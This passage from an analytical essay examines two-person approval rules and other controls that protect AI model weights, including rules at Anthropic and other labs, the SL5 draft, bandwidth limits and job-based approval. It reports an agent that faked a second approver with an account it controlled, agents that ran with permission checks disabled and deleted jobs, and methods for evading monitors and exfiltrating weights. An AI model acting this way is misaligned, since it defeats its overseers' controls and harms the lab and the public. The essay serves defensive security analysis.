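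If the screeners had recognised and caught every image in that 34%, they would have needed to catch only 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. A company can check its own seeded requests by mixing them with real ones and asking someone outside the approval team to pick out the seeded ones. If that person can, the seeded requests need to be more realistic.

An approver may also mistake a real attack for a test. This does little harm if they refuse the request, but they may not bother to report it. Approvers should therefore report every suspicious request in the same way, and the security team should treat each one as real until the test team confirms that it was a test.

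Tests can also damage trust. Lain, Jost and colleagues found that phishing exercises could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence. People are less likely to feel tricked if they know when they agree to become approvers that they will be tested, even if they don't know when. San Diego's employees knew that they would receive fake emails and that the results would not affect their employment.

### Testing people who never agreed to it

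Outsiders have made no such agreement. Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, lets anyone propose changes and depends on reviewers to examine them. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether those reviewers would notice deliberately flawed code. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that they sent five changes from two accounts with false identities.

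None of the deliberately flawed code reached the main version of Linux, as TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported in 2021. But the reviewers no longer knew which of the University of Minnesota's other contributions they could trust. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they had to re-examine 435 of them. If each took 15 minutes, the work would have taken about 109 hours. The university apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

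The researchers had reason not to warn reviewers, who may behave differently when they expect a test. But they could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling the individual reviewers. The leaders could then have blocked the flawed code and vouched for the university's other work.

GAO also deceived people who hadn't agreed to a test, but it was working for Congress and took some care to limit the harm. For instance, it did not apply for federal research money, partly because a fake application might have displaced a genuine one. The test still had severe consequences for Coast, which announced within weeks of the hearing that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. A private company doesn't have GAO's public mandate, so it should get permission from a supplier's management before it tests the supplier's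 staff.

### Has any AI lab published such a test?

No AI lab appears to have published a seeded test of the people who approve access to its model weights. The closest published work is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code, but it used paid testers working alone, so its results don't show how a lab's security staff would perform.

Labs may have run such tests privately, and they have good reason to keep the seeded requests secret. They could still publish how many they sent, how many got past one approver and how many got past both.

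## What approval rules do AI labs apply to model weights?

Anthropic requires a second person to approve an employee's access to model weights, but it doesn't claim that this would stop a determined thief among the employees allowed to request access. Other labs' published policies mostly set goals rather than procedures. The strictest proposal, a draft standard from March 2026, describes security that labs might reach in 2028 or 2029.

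### Who needs the weights?

A training program changes a model's weights continually and saves copies so that it can restart after a fault. Once the model is on sale, every group of machines that serves customers needs a copy. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also lists fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the numbers inside a model to learn how it works.

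Programs do most of this work using standing access, a permission that doesn't require a new request each time. For example, an automated account loads the weights if a server restarts at 3 a.m. People need access when something breaks, such as a training run, or when they want to try something new, such as examining yesterday's saved copy of the weights. A lab that runs many experiments can expect such requests every day.

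Granting access for longer reduces the number of requests but leaves more accounts with access at any given moment. Suppose 100 engineers each need the weights on two days a week. If access lasts eight hours, their colleagues handle 200 requests a week, and an intruder who takes over an engineer's account at a random moment has about a 10% chance of finding access open. If access lasts a week, their colleagues handle only 100 requests, but the intruder always finds access open.

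A thief can also bypass the approval system by changing a program that has standing access. Labs therefore also need code review, so that no one acting alone can change those programs.

### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic published its two-party rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The rule, which requires a security key and a stated reason and grants access that expires, is one of more than 100 security controls that Anthropic counted in the set. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) specifies that the second party must authorise the request when it is made.

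That timing prevents someone from collecting approvals in advance the way Drift's attacker did. But the description leaves out how long access lasts, who chooses the second party, and whether that person can see what the employee will run.

Anthropic's rule is meant to make it less likely that "a compromise of any one user account" exposes the weights. The ASL-3 standard covers threats from "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes threats from "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

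Everyone who can make a request under the two-party rule is therefore a sophisticated insider, whom the standard does not cover. The rule may well deter some of them from stealing weights, because they would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. But Anthropic promises protection only against people who would have to steal or borrow someone else's access.

The standard also excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, because Anthropic expects the model to add little to what they can already do. That reasoning doesn't apply to insiders, because an employee who steals the weights can sell or publish them, and they may then reach the criminals and terrorists the standard is meant to keep out. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a more practical reason for excluding sophisticated insiders, saying that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

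### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic runs its models partly in other companies' data centres. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the model weights are at most as safe as those companies make them. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft if a senior executive there supported the theft.

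Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to all cloud providers and had made no exceptions. A colleague replied that the threat Habryka described was out of scope, because a May 2025 policy change had excluded sophisticated insiders, and people at a partner company could count as insiders. Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

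Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and his critics thought it even less likely, since a cloud company caught stealing from a customer could lose far more than it gained. But his argument about the wording was good. The colleague admitted he didn't know why the definition referred to anyone with access to the *systems* rather than to people authorised to use the weights, and said he would argue for a clearer version. In April 2026 Anthropic was still using the same definition.

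The dispute matters for the approval rule because someone who controls a machine may be able to copy its memory without filing a request with Anthropic. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including approval of access to deployed models. The partners' approval systems are therefore as important as Anthropic's own.

### What has changed since 2025?

The rule has changed little. Anthropic said in its risk reports for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that "a second employee" must approve requests for weights and other sensitive resources. Both reports attach a footnote to this sentence, but Anthropic removed the footnote's text from the public versions, citing public safety in February and intellectual property in April. The missing text could describe a serious exception or only a technical detail.

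ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's next report, covers the period to July. Two-party approval was still among the ten main controls for protecting weights. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope, and Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet stop them or the most capable states.

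According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a security drive in April that cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Accounts with standing access can be used to bypass the approval rule, so removing some of them may have protected the weights more than adding a third approver would. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of accounts before or after the cut. The NSA claimed a similar reduction after Snowden's leak without knowing how many privileged users it had started with.

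Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, so that a malicious insider can't use a model to cause a catastrophe. A two-person rule would only weakly restrain a chief executive who could dismiss the second person. Anthropic says it can't on its own commit to following these recommendations while its competitors do less. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

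### What have other labs published?

OpenAI described a similar rule in June 2024, almost a year before Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement. It said that granting access to research storage with sensitive weights required approval from more than one party. The statement described OpenAI's practice at the time and didn't commit the company to continuing it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, criticised OpenAI's safety framework for committing to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

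Google engineers have written in detail about multi-party approval in the company's general systems, including approval from locked-down phones, but their account doesn't show which of these controls protect the weights of its Gemini models. Nevo reported that Google DeepMind planned only the second of five security levels for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. His essay is more than a year old, and both companies may have tightened their policies since.

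Under Meta's 2025 framework, only a small group of researchers or experts can access a model that is too dangerous to release. xAI's 2025 framework sets a goal of preventing motivated attackers without state backing from stealing its Grok models. A lab could pursue either aim with or without a second approver.

Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. After publication, theft hardly matters, and nobody can recall the copies. The most important approval for these companies, and for Meta when it releases weights, is therefore the approval to publish. A rule that covers only access to the storage system would not apply to that decision.

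### RAND's five levels

Nevo co-wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. The report identified 38 ways to attack a lab and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
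| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's SL3 covers threats from insiders, but Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 excludes insiders with access to weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. That rating seems high for Anthropic, which doesn't claim to stop the insiders who could do the most damage.

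The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. Developers can replace the recommended measures with others that achieve the same objectives, so the code doesn't require a lab to adopt a two-person rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the chapter as the main basis for an example policy that any developer can copy.

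### The SL5 draft

The draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) is much more specific. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5 and probably won't reach it before AI can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

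Their draft has three requirements that bear on approval:

- Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a "custodian" with the highest of five clearances.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times in the secure areas, and anyone who isn't a custodian needs an escort.
- No one may write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights. All code must first pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature.

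Under a simple two-person rule, the second approver may be no harder to corrupt than the first. To address this weakness, custodians would go through interviews and reference checks, be screened again every 13 months, and face restrictions on what they do after leaving. But according to the draft, private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can, and labs may need government help.

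The ban on interactive code could do more to protect the weights than either of the other two requirements, because an approver who reviews a finished program knows what will run, but one who approves a debugging session has to trust the engineer. The ban would also slow debugging, since an engineer who wanted to try five small fixes would have to get each one tested and signed. The draft lets researchers experiment freely outside the systems that hold the weights. That suits much of their work, but it doesn't help with a fault that appears only when the full model is running.

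Keeping two custodians in one secure area around the clock would take 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time custodians, not counting cover for leave. The NSA has struggled for years to apply a two-person rule to its server rooms.

### Can an AI model be the second person?

An AI agent working for an employee can write an access request and a convincing justification. Anthropic's rule still requires a person to use the security key, but that person may do so without reading what the agent wrote. The second employee could then be the first human to examine the request.

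The published wording seems to bar models from approving access to weights. Anthropic's 2025 description said "a second party", which is ambiguous, but its 2026 reports say "a second employee". The SL5 draft asks for two "individuals", one of them a custodian who has been interviewed and has provided references. An explicit ban would be clearer, because these texts were evidently written with people in mind, and a lab that wanted a model to approve requests could still argue that they don't settle the question.

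In 2025 Anthropic used Claude to "augment" its review of routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up the second review of small updates to changes a person had already approved. A thief could try to exploit the faster second review by getting a harmless change approved and then adding the harmful part as a small update. In April 2026 Anthropic said that people review code before it is merged into shared codebases, and that a Claude model separately looks for security flaws and for differences between what a change does and what its author says it does.

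Having a model check every change in addition to a human reviewer is a clear gain, because the model doesn't get bored or worry about offending a colleague. It can still lose track of a danger among a lot of harmless material. Anthropic tested two versions of an AI monitor that watches its agents on 20 difficult cases, with three runs each.

| Material around the bad action | Caught by the two versions |
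|---|---|
| None added | 90% and 87% |
| 200,000 tokens of harmless text before it | 68% and 63% |
| The same amount both before and after it | 5% and 32% |

A token is a word or part of a word, so 200,000 tokens is about as long as two novels. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like its real system, which runs the monitor many times during a long session. The results still suggest that a model should review a request in small pieces, much as a human approver should.

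Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. In February, Anthropic described its employees' review of Claude Code's commands as weak, probably because nearly all the commands they saw were harmless.

If one Claude model writes a change and another reviews it, both may miss the same errors, a common-cause failure like two nurses misreading the same label. A model from another company might make different mistakes, but the lab would have to show its most sensitive code to a competitor's model or run an outside model on its own machines.

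An agent may also fake the second approver. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity test 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards off and internet access on. According to ai.rud.is, ten of the runs led to unauthorised actions against real targets. In the most serious, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change. Software that only checks whether the two accounts differ can't detect this. Requiring someone to touch a physical key would be a good defence, provided that no employee touches it on an agent's behalf.

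Agents don't always need approval. ai.rud.is also describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made it start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it, because its monitoring didn't cover the agents. It discovered the problem from the missing jobs. The account doesn't mention a risk to weights, but an approval rule for people gives little protection if agents inherit their access and nobody monitors the agents.

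Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of the danger, and leave measures aimed specifically at such models to later drafts.

### What have outsiders checked?

Almost everything public about how these rules work comes from the labs. Anthropic says outside auditors examined an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds several general security certifications and hires people to attack its systems. But it hasn't published results showing how often approvers refuse a request for weights, or how many requests bypass them.

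For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February report, which should include the footnote on two-party approval that is missing from the public version. However, reading about the approval rule doesn't test whether it works. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking a different control, Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A similar test of the approval system could start with an ordinary employee's account and a plausible reason for wanting the weights.

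## Which lessons carry over to model weights, which can be copied?

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. If it does, it can't get the copy back. Most approval rules protect assets whose theft is easier to notice or reverse, so a lab that borrows such a rule has to check whether it depends on noticing or reversing a theft.

### Four assets compared

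| | Nuclear warhead | Bank money | DNS root key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes, an empty rack | Yes, a lower balance | Not if the thief copies it | No |
| Can the owner reverse it? | Perhaps, by finding the warhead | Often, if banks act quickly | No, but the owner can replace the key | No |
| How often do people need access? | Regularly for maintenance, almost never for use | All day | Usually four times a year | Daily, at a lab that runs many experiments |
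| Can people use it without exposing it? | Not for maintenance | Mostly, since a payment risks only its own amount | Yes, inside an HSM | Customers can, but the machines that run the model normally hold a readable copy |
| Who bears the loss? | The public | The bank or its customer | Internet users | The lab and the public |

The root key seems most like weights, because a thief could copy either and leave the original in place. But a root key is useful only while other computers trust it, and its operator can switch them to a new one, although the last planned change took two and a half years. A lab cannot revoke stolen weights, because they run on any sufficiently powerful machines. As Anthropic noted in 2025, thieves who run a stolen model on their own machines also escape the lab's monitoring and safeguards.

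A lab may at least be able to prove that a stolen copy is its own. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) recommend hiding a forensic watermark in the weights, a method they found inexpensive and reasonably robust. A watermark could help investigators trace a leak, but it can't disable the stolen model.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Banks can tolerate imperfect approvals partly because a large payment often passes through several institutions before anyone can spend it. In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers at Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to the SWIFT network to request transfers from its account in New York. Fortune (2016) reported that they tried to take $951 million. The requests carried valid SWIFT authentication, so whatever controls the bank had on outgoing messages had already failed.

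The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the account, first rejected all 35 requests because of formatting errors, according to *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016). The thieves corrected the requests and resent them the same day. This time the New York Fed blocked 30 and paid five.

| What happened to the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| The New York Fed blocked it | $850 million |
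| It went towards Sri Lanka and came back | $20 million |
| It reached the Philippines | $81 million |

Bangladesh Bank therefore kept or got back about 91% of what the thieves had requested. Much of this was luck. The New York Fed had flagged the 30 requests for a sanctions review, and no one suspected fraud until afterwards. The $20 million came back because the thieves had misspelled "foundation". But each extra institution and each hour of processing added another chance for accidents like these to stop or reverse a transfer.

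The remaining $81 million shows how quickly that chance can disappear. Bangladesh Bank sued Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the money. The New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023) sets out Bangladesh Bank's allegations, which RCBC disputes and the judge had not yet tested. On the Friday evening after the theft, RCBC put a hold on the accounts but removed it about 45 minutes later. Bangladesh Bank sent messages to stop the payments, but RCBC had logged out of SWIFT over a holiday weekend and did not log back in until Tuesday morning. It then let about $58.2 million leave the accounts, and restored the hold more than six hours after receiving the messages.

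Recovery has been slow since then. RCBC returned $68,000 in 2016, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). A casino operator handed over about $15 million during a Philippine Senate investigation, and prosecutors asked a court to award it to Bangladesh, the Philippine Department of Finance reported. An appeals court in New York let the lawsuit continue in 2024 but dismissed some of the claims, according to *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024). In Bangladesh, the investigators' report in the criminal case was postponed for the hundredth time in November 2026, according to bdnews24.com (2026).

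Investigators could still trace the money to particular accounts, and a court can order someone to repay it. A thief who returns a copied file can keep another copy. A time lock can delay the start of a weight transfer, but nobody can cancel the transfer once it has finished.

### Who pays when a customer declines dual control?

American law also gives companies a financial reason to accept a second approval. *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), decided by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, concerned a Missouri company that held money for people buying property. Its bank offered dual control, in which a second employee would log in and approve each transfer. Choice Escrow declined and signed a waiver. In November 2009 it asked the bank about a fraud warning it had received, and the bank recommended dual control again, but the company still declined.

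Four months later, thieves used malware to steal one employee's login and imitate that employee's computer. They sent $440,000 to Cyprus, and attempts to recover it failed.

Under the law governing such transfers, the bank normally bears the loss from a forged payment order. It can pass the loss to the customer if the two agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A reasonable procedure that the customer declined in writing can also count in the bank's favour. The Eighth Circuit therefore credited BancorpSouth with a control that Choice Escrow had never used, and the company bore the loss. The court also rejected the company's argument that reasonable security required a person to check every order for irregularities.

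Courts sometimes side with the customer. A law journal's case note, *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), contrasts that decision with *Patco v. People's United Bank*, in which another appeals court found the bank's procedures unreasonable and ruled for the customer. The two cases give banks a reason to offer good controls and customers a reason to accept them.

An AI lab that declines a stricter rule doesn't face the same incentive, because other people may bear most of the harm. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and the public $9 billion, and a new control would cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point at a cost of $50 million a year. The control would save the lab an average of $10 million a year, which is less than the lab would spend on it. Counting the public's losses too, it would save an average of $100 million a year, so it is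 worth having. Liability law could move some of the public's loss onto the lab, but victims would have to show that a stolen model contributed to their injury, which may be very hard.

### Why nuclear practice fits poorly

The nuclear two-person rule is probably the most famous, but launches are so rare that a crew can spend years practising for one it never carries out. A lab's staff may request access to weights every day, and its customers use the model every second. A rule that ties up two people for a whole shift is much less practical for routine research than for a missile.

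The launch rule also controls an action. If two officers refuse a false order, the missile stays in its silo, which prevents the harm. With weights, possession is enough to make harm possible, because anyone who has a copy can decide later what to do with it without anyone else's agreement.

Warheads are physical, so the Air Force can count them. It lost track of six at Minot for 36 hours, but once it had all six back, it could be sure that nobody had kept any. A lab can count the copies of a model's weights on its own machines, but it can't learn from that count whether copies exist elsewhere.

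The state also vets launch crews, and military law punishes a team member who fails to stop a wrong act. A private lab can't vet its staff as thoroughly or hold them to military discipline.

Nuclear practice does carry over to one part of the problem, the risk that someone in the server room copies weights onto a drive. Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a second person in the room makes it harder to plug one in. The Air Force's requirement that the second person be able to recognise a wrong act also applies.

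### Using weights without releasing them

Root keys are a better comparison, because a hardware security module uses the key without releasing it. A dishonest participant in a key ceremony who gets a fraudulent signature still has not stolen the key.

Doing the same for weights is harder because of their size. A cryptographic key is a few hundred or a few thousand bits long and fits in one small device, whereas a large model runs across many AI chips that constantly exchange data. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes that each chip work rather like an HSM. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them only internally, in memory the host computer could not read. Before receiving them, the chip would use a built-in key to prove its identity and show which software it was running.

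Current chips do only part of this. In March 2026, the same draft noted that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host's processor and that chip makers did not promise protection against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now.

Isolation also doesn't stop misuse. Someone who controls the machines that send requests to an isolated model could use it to do harm without stealing it, much as DigiNotar's intruder obtained false certificates without extracting its keys. Misuse is still better than theft, because the lab can cut off that person's access once it notices.

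### Approving a job instead of access

At Anthropic, a second person approves an employee's access to weights for a limited time. If the employee can read the weights and the network is fast, even a short period is enough to copy them. A 2 TB file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

A safer design asks people to approve a *job*, meaning a fixed program that runs inside isolated hardware and returns a limited result. Suppose a researcher wants to see how a model's internal activity changes across 10,000 prompts. The request would work like this:

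1. The researcher submits the program, and the system records a hash of the program and everything it loads.
2. Two approvers inspect the program and see which model it can read, where the result will go, and how large the result can be.
3. The hardware decrypts the weights only if the hash of the program matches the approved one.
4. The program runs, and the system releases a result of up to 10 megabytes.
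5. The approval expires, and neither the researcher nor the approvers have had a readable copy of the weights.

If the approvers let a job through by mistake, the researcher gets at most 10 MB, or 0.0005% of a 2 TB file. Stealing the whole file this way would take 200,000 jobs.

The limit has to apply to the total as well as to each job, just as a bank has to add up payments that a clerk has split to stay below a threshold. Thiergart and colleagues warn of a related attack that extracts data by combining operations that are each authorised. For example, one approved job might write part of the weights to temporary storage, and another might include whatever it finds there in its results. Clearing the storage between jobs would prevent that attack, but approvers who look at one request at a time can't be expected to foresee every combination.

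### Limiting outgoing bandwidth

Approvers will sometimes pass a program that hides something, so the hardware must also limit how fast data can leave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are unusual among secrets because the file is so large. A thief can send out an email or a piece of source code in a moment, but sending weights over a slow enough connection can take weeks.

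Two terabytes is 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 10 megabits per second, sending them takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18.5 days. An eight-hour session at that speed could release 36 gigabytes, which is 1.8% of the file.

The limit has to apply to all traffic leaving the protected area combined. If 100 jobs each had their own 10-megabit connection, together they could send the whole file in less than four and a half hours. The limit should also be built into the hardware, because an intruder who takes over the servers could raise a limit set in software.

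Anthropic introduced preliminary bandwidth controls in 2025. It expected to tighten them over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Even the early version required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks.

A limit of 10 megabits per second on outgoing data allows 108 gigabytes a day, which is more than enough for researchers' results but too little for a large public service. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text compression can help secure model weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. A limit just high enough to serve OpenAI's customers would therefore delay a thief by only about a day.

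One proposal is to compress a model's answers before they leave the lab and restore them outside. Language models are good at this because they can largely predict the next word, and the best lossless method tested shrank chatbot conversations to about a tenth their original size. The lab could then set its limit on outgoing data ten times lower, delaying a thief by about ten days. In another test, a strong model answered ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker one, which takes only ten bits per response, but the weaker model often still got the answer wrong.

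### How thieves can get around the limit

Brown and colleagues point out that thieves can also compress a model, and that they can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training, whereas a lab needs its compressed model to run quickly. They shrank a small open model 16-fold, retrained it on a tiny fraction of the original amount of data, and lost only 1.6% accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Results from larger models suggest that 100-fold compression may be possible, though they did not restore a large model to show that it still worked.

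| Outgoing limit | 2 TB uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days |

These times understate how long a theft would take. Labs often compress their own models two- or fourfold, so a thief would gain less by compressing them further. The times also assume that the thief uses the entire connection, which would block legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. Using a tenth of it would take ten times as long.

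A delay is useful only if somebody is looking for the theft. If the lab has a 5% chance of detecting it each day, a thief copying the weights at 10 megabits per second succeeds 39% of the time without compression and 94% with 16-fold compression. Better monitoring and a lower limit on transfer speed therefore reinforce each other.

Many small leaks are harder to notice than one large transfer. An attacker who controls a server can hide data in a model's ordinary answers by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning the model on a trusted server with the same random numbers and checking whether it picks the same words. In the paper's example, this increased the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days.

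The check is not perfect, because tiny numerical differences between machines also change some words. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up the evidence over many answers. It caught every simulated attack by someone who didn't know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew them could hide changes among the closest choices. On one model, such an attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without being detected.

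At that rate, 2 TB of uncompressed weights would need more than 500 trillion tokens. A reader commenting on the compression post roughly estimated Google's entire output at 100 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, so the theft would have taken all of that output for more than five months. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers.

Encryption replaces a large secret, the weights, with a small one, the key. If an attacker has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly protected server, leaking the key completes the theft, and the key is too small for any practical bandwidth limit to stop it. The key therefore has to stay inside the hardware, and the encrypted copies need protection too.

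*Physical removal* avoids the network. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker can't walk out with a drive. A lab needs locked racks, searches and a second person in the room to guard against someone who can.

*Legitimate transfers* are the hardest exception to close, because a lab has to deliver weights to each new data centre. Under the SL5 draft, anything above the bandwidth limit would travel on encrypted physical media. That might rule out training one model across several sites, which involves frequent large exchanges of data. Moving a finished model is easier because it happens rarely enough for a scripted, witnessed procedure like a root key ceremony. The lab could encrypt each drive so that only approved machines at the destination can read it, which would make the drive useless to anyone who stole it in transit.

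### Would staff work around it?

The main argument against these measures is that they would slow research and frustrated researchers would evade them. If 300 researchers each lost two hours a week to approvals, the lab would lose the equivalent of 15 full-time researchers, while its competitors might lose none.

Workarounds are also a realistic risk. When Choice Escrow declined dual control, its director explained that one employee was often alone in the office and that a second approval would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words". If the bank had required dual control, employees might have shared passwords, as staff at Punjab National Bank did. A researcher who can't wait for an approval might copy weights to a less protected cluster. A thief needs only one such copy, so the rule can fail completely even if nearly everyone follows it.

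Much of the work that uses model weights already consists of fixed jobs. The programs that train a model and serve it to customers normally run without anyone typing commands into them, so requiring approval for exact versions of those programs should add relatively little work. The rule would mainly burden people who debug the full model or study its internals.

A lab could lighten that burden by approving common research tools once and letting people rerun them with different prompts, within a limit on total output. Researchers could test new methods on smaller or older models before requesting time on the protected model. When an engineer needs to explore a fault interactively, a session with no outside connection is safer than ordinary access.

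The SL5 Task Force wants labs to prepare now so that they can switch to the full standard within six months of deciding to. This would spare them years of friction if the threat never becomes serious enough to justify the switch. But the NSA introduced its two-person rule for server rooms in a hurry, and was still struggling with it almost nine years later. Labs would do better to start early by using the job system on a few valuable models, so that they can fix its worst delays before an emergency.

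Critics are right that a weaker rule would protect the weights better than one so slow that people routinely bypass it. Such delays are a reason to measure waiting times and bypasses and to provide enough approvers, but a poor reason to give researchers readable copies of the weights. A stolen model cannot be recovered, whereas faster approvals can make up for lost time.

### Which lessons carry over?

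| Lesson from other fields | Does it carry over? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Give approvers separate credentials and secure account recovery | Yes | Attackers steal or borrow logins in the same ways, whatever the logins protect |
| Send approvers fewer requests | Yes | People miss rare dangers in any long series of harmless requests |
| Show approvers what will really happen | Yes | The screen should state what a job can read and how much it can send |
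| Test approvers with seeded requests | Yes | The requests should lead to decoy weights |
| Rotate approvers or assign them at random | With changes | Few people may understand the code, so the lab has to train more |
| Keep the secret inside hardware | With changes | Weights need many chips, and their output needs a limit |
| Hold witnessed ceremonies | With changes | They suit rare acts, such as moving or publishing weights |
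| Require two people in the room | With changes | This hinders physical theft but not a remote copy |
| Lower the quorum to avoid delays | With changes | The lab should do this only where a mistake releases very little |
| Reverse a bad transfer afterwards | No | The thief keeps the copy |
| Replace a stolen key | No | Stolen weights work without anyone's trust |
| Leave the loss with whoever declined the control | No | Much of the harm may fall on other people |

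The change to the quorum needs the most care. A lower quorum suits most company payments. But for an action that would release all the weights, such as a transfer to another company's data centre, a lab should require more approvers, including somebody outside the team that wants the transfer, and accept the delays. It can be much less strict about a job that returns 10 megabytes. Two approvers may be enough for a new program, and software could approve later runs of it until the total output reaches a set limit.
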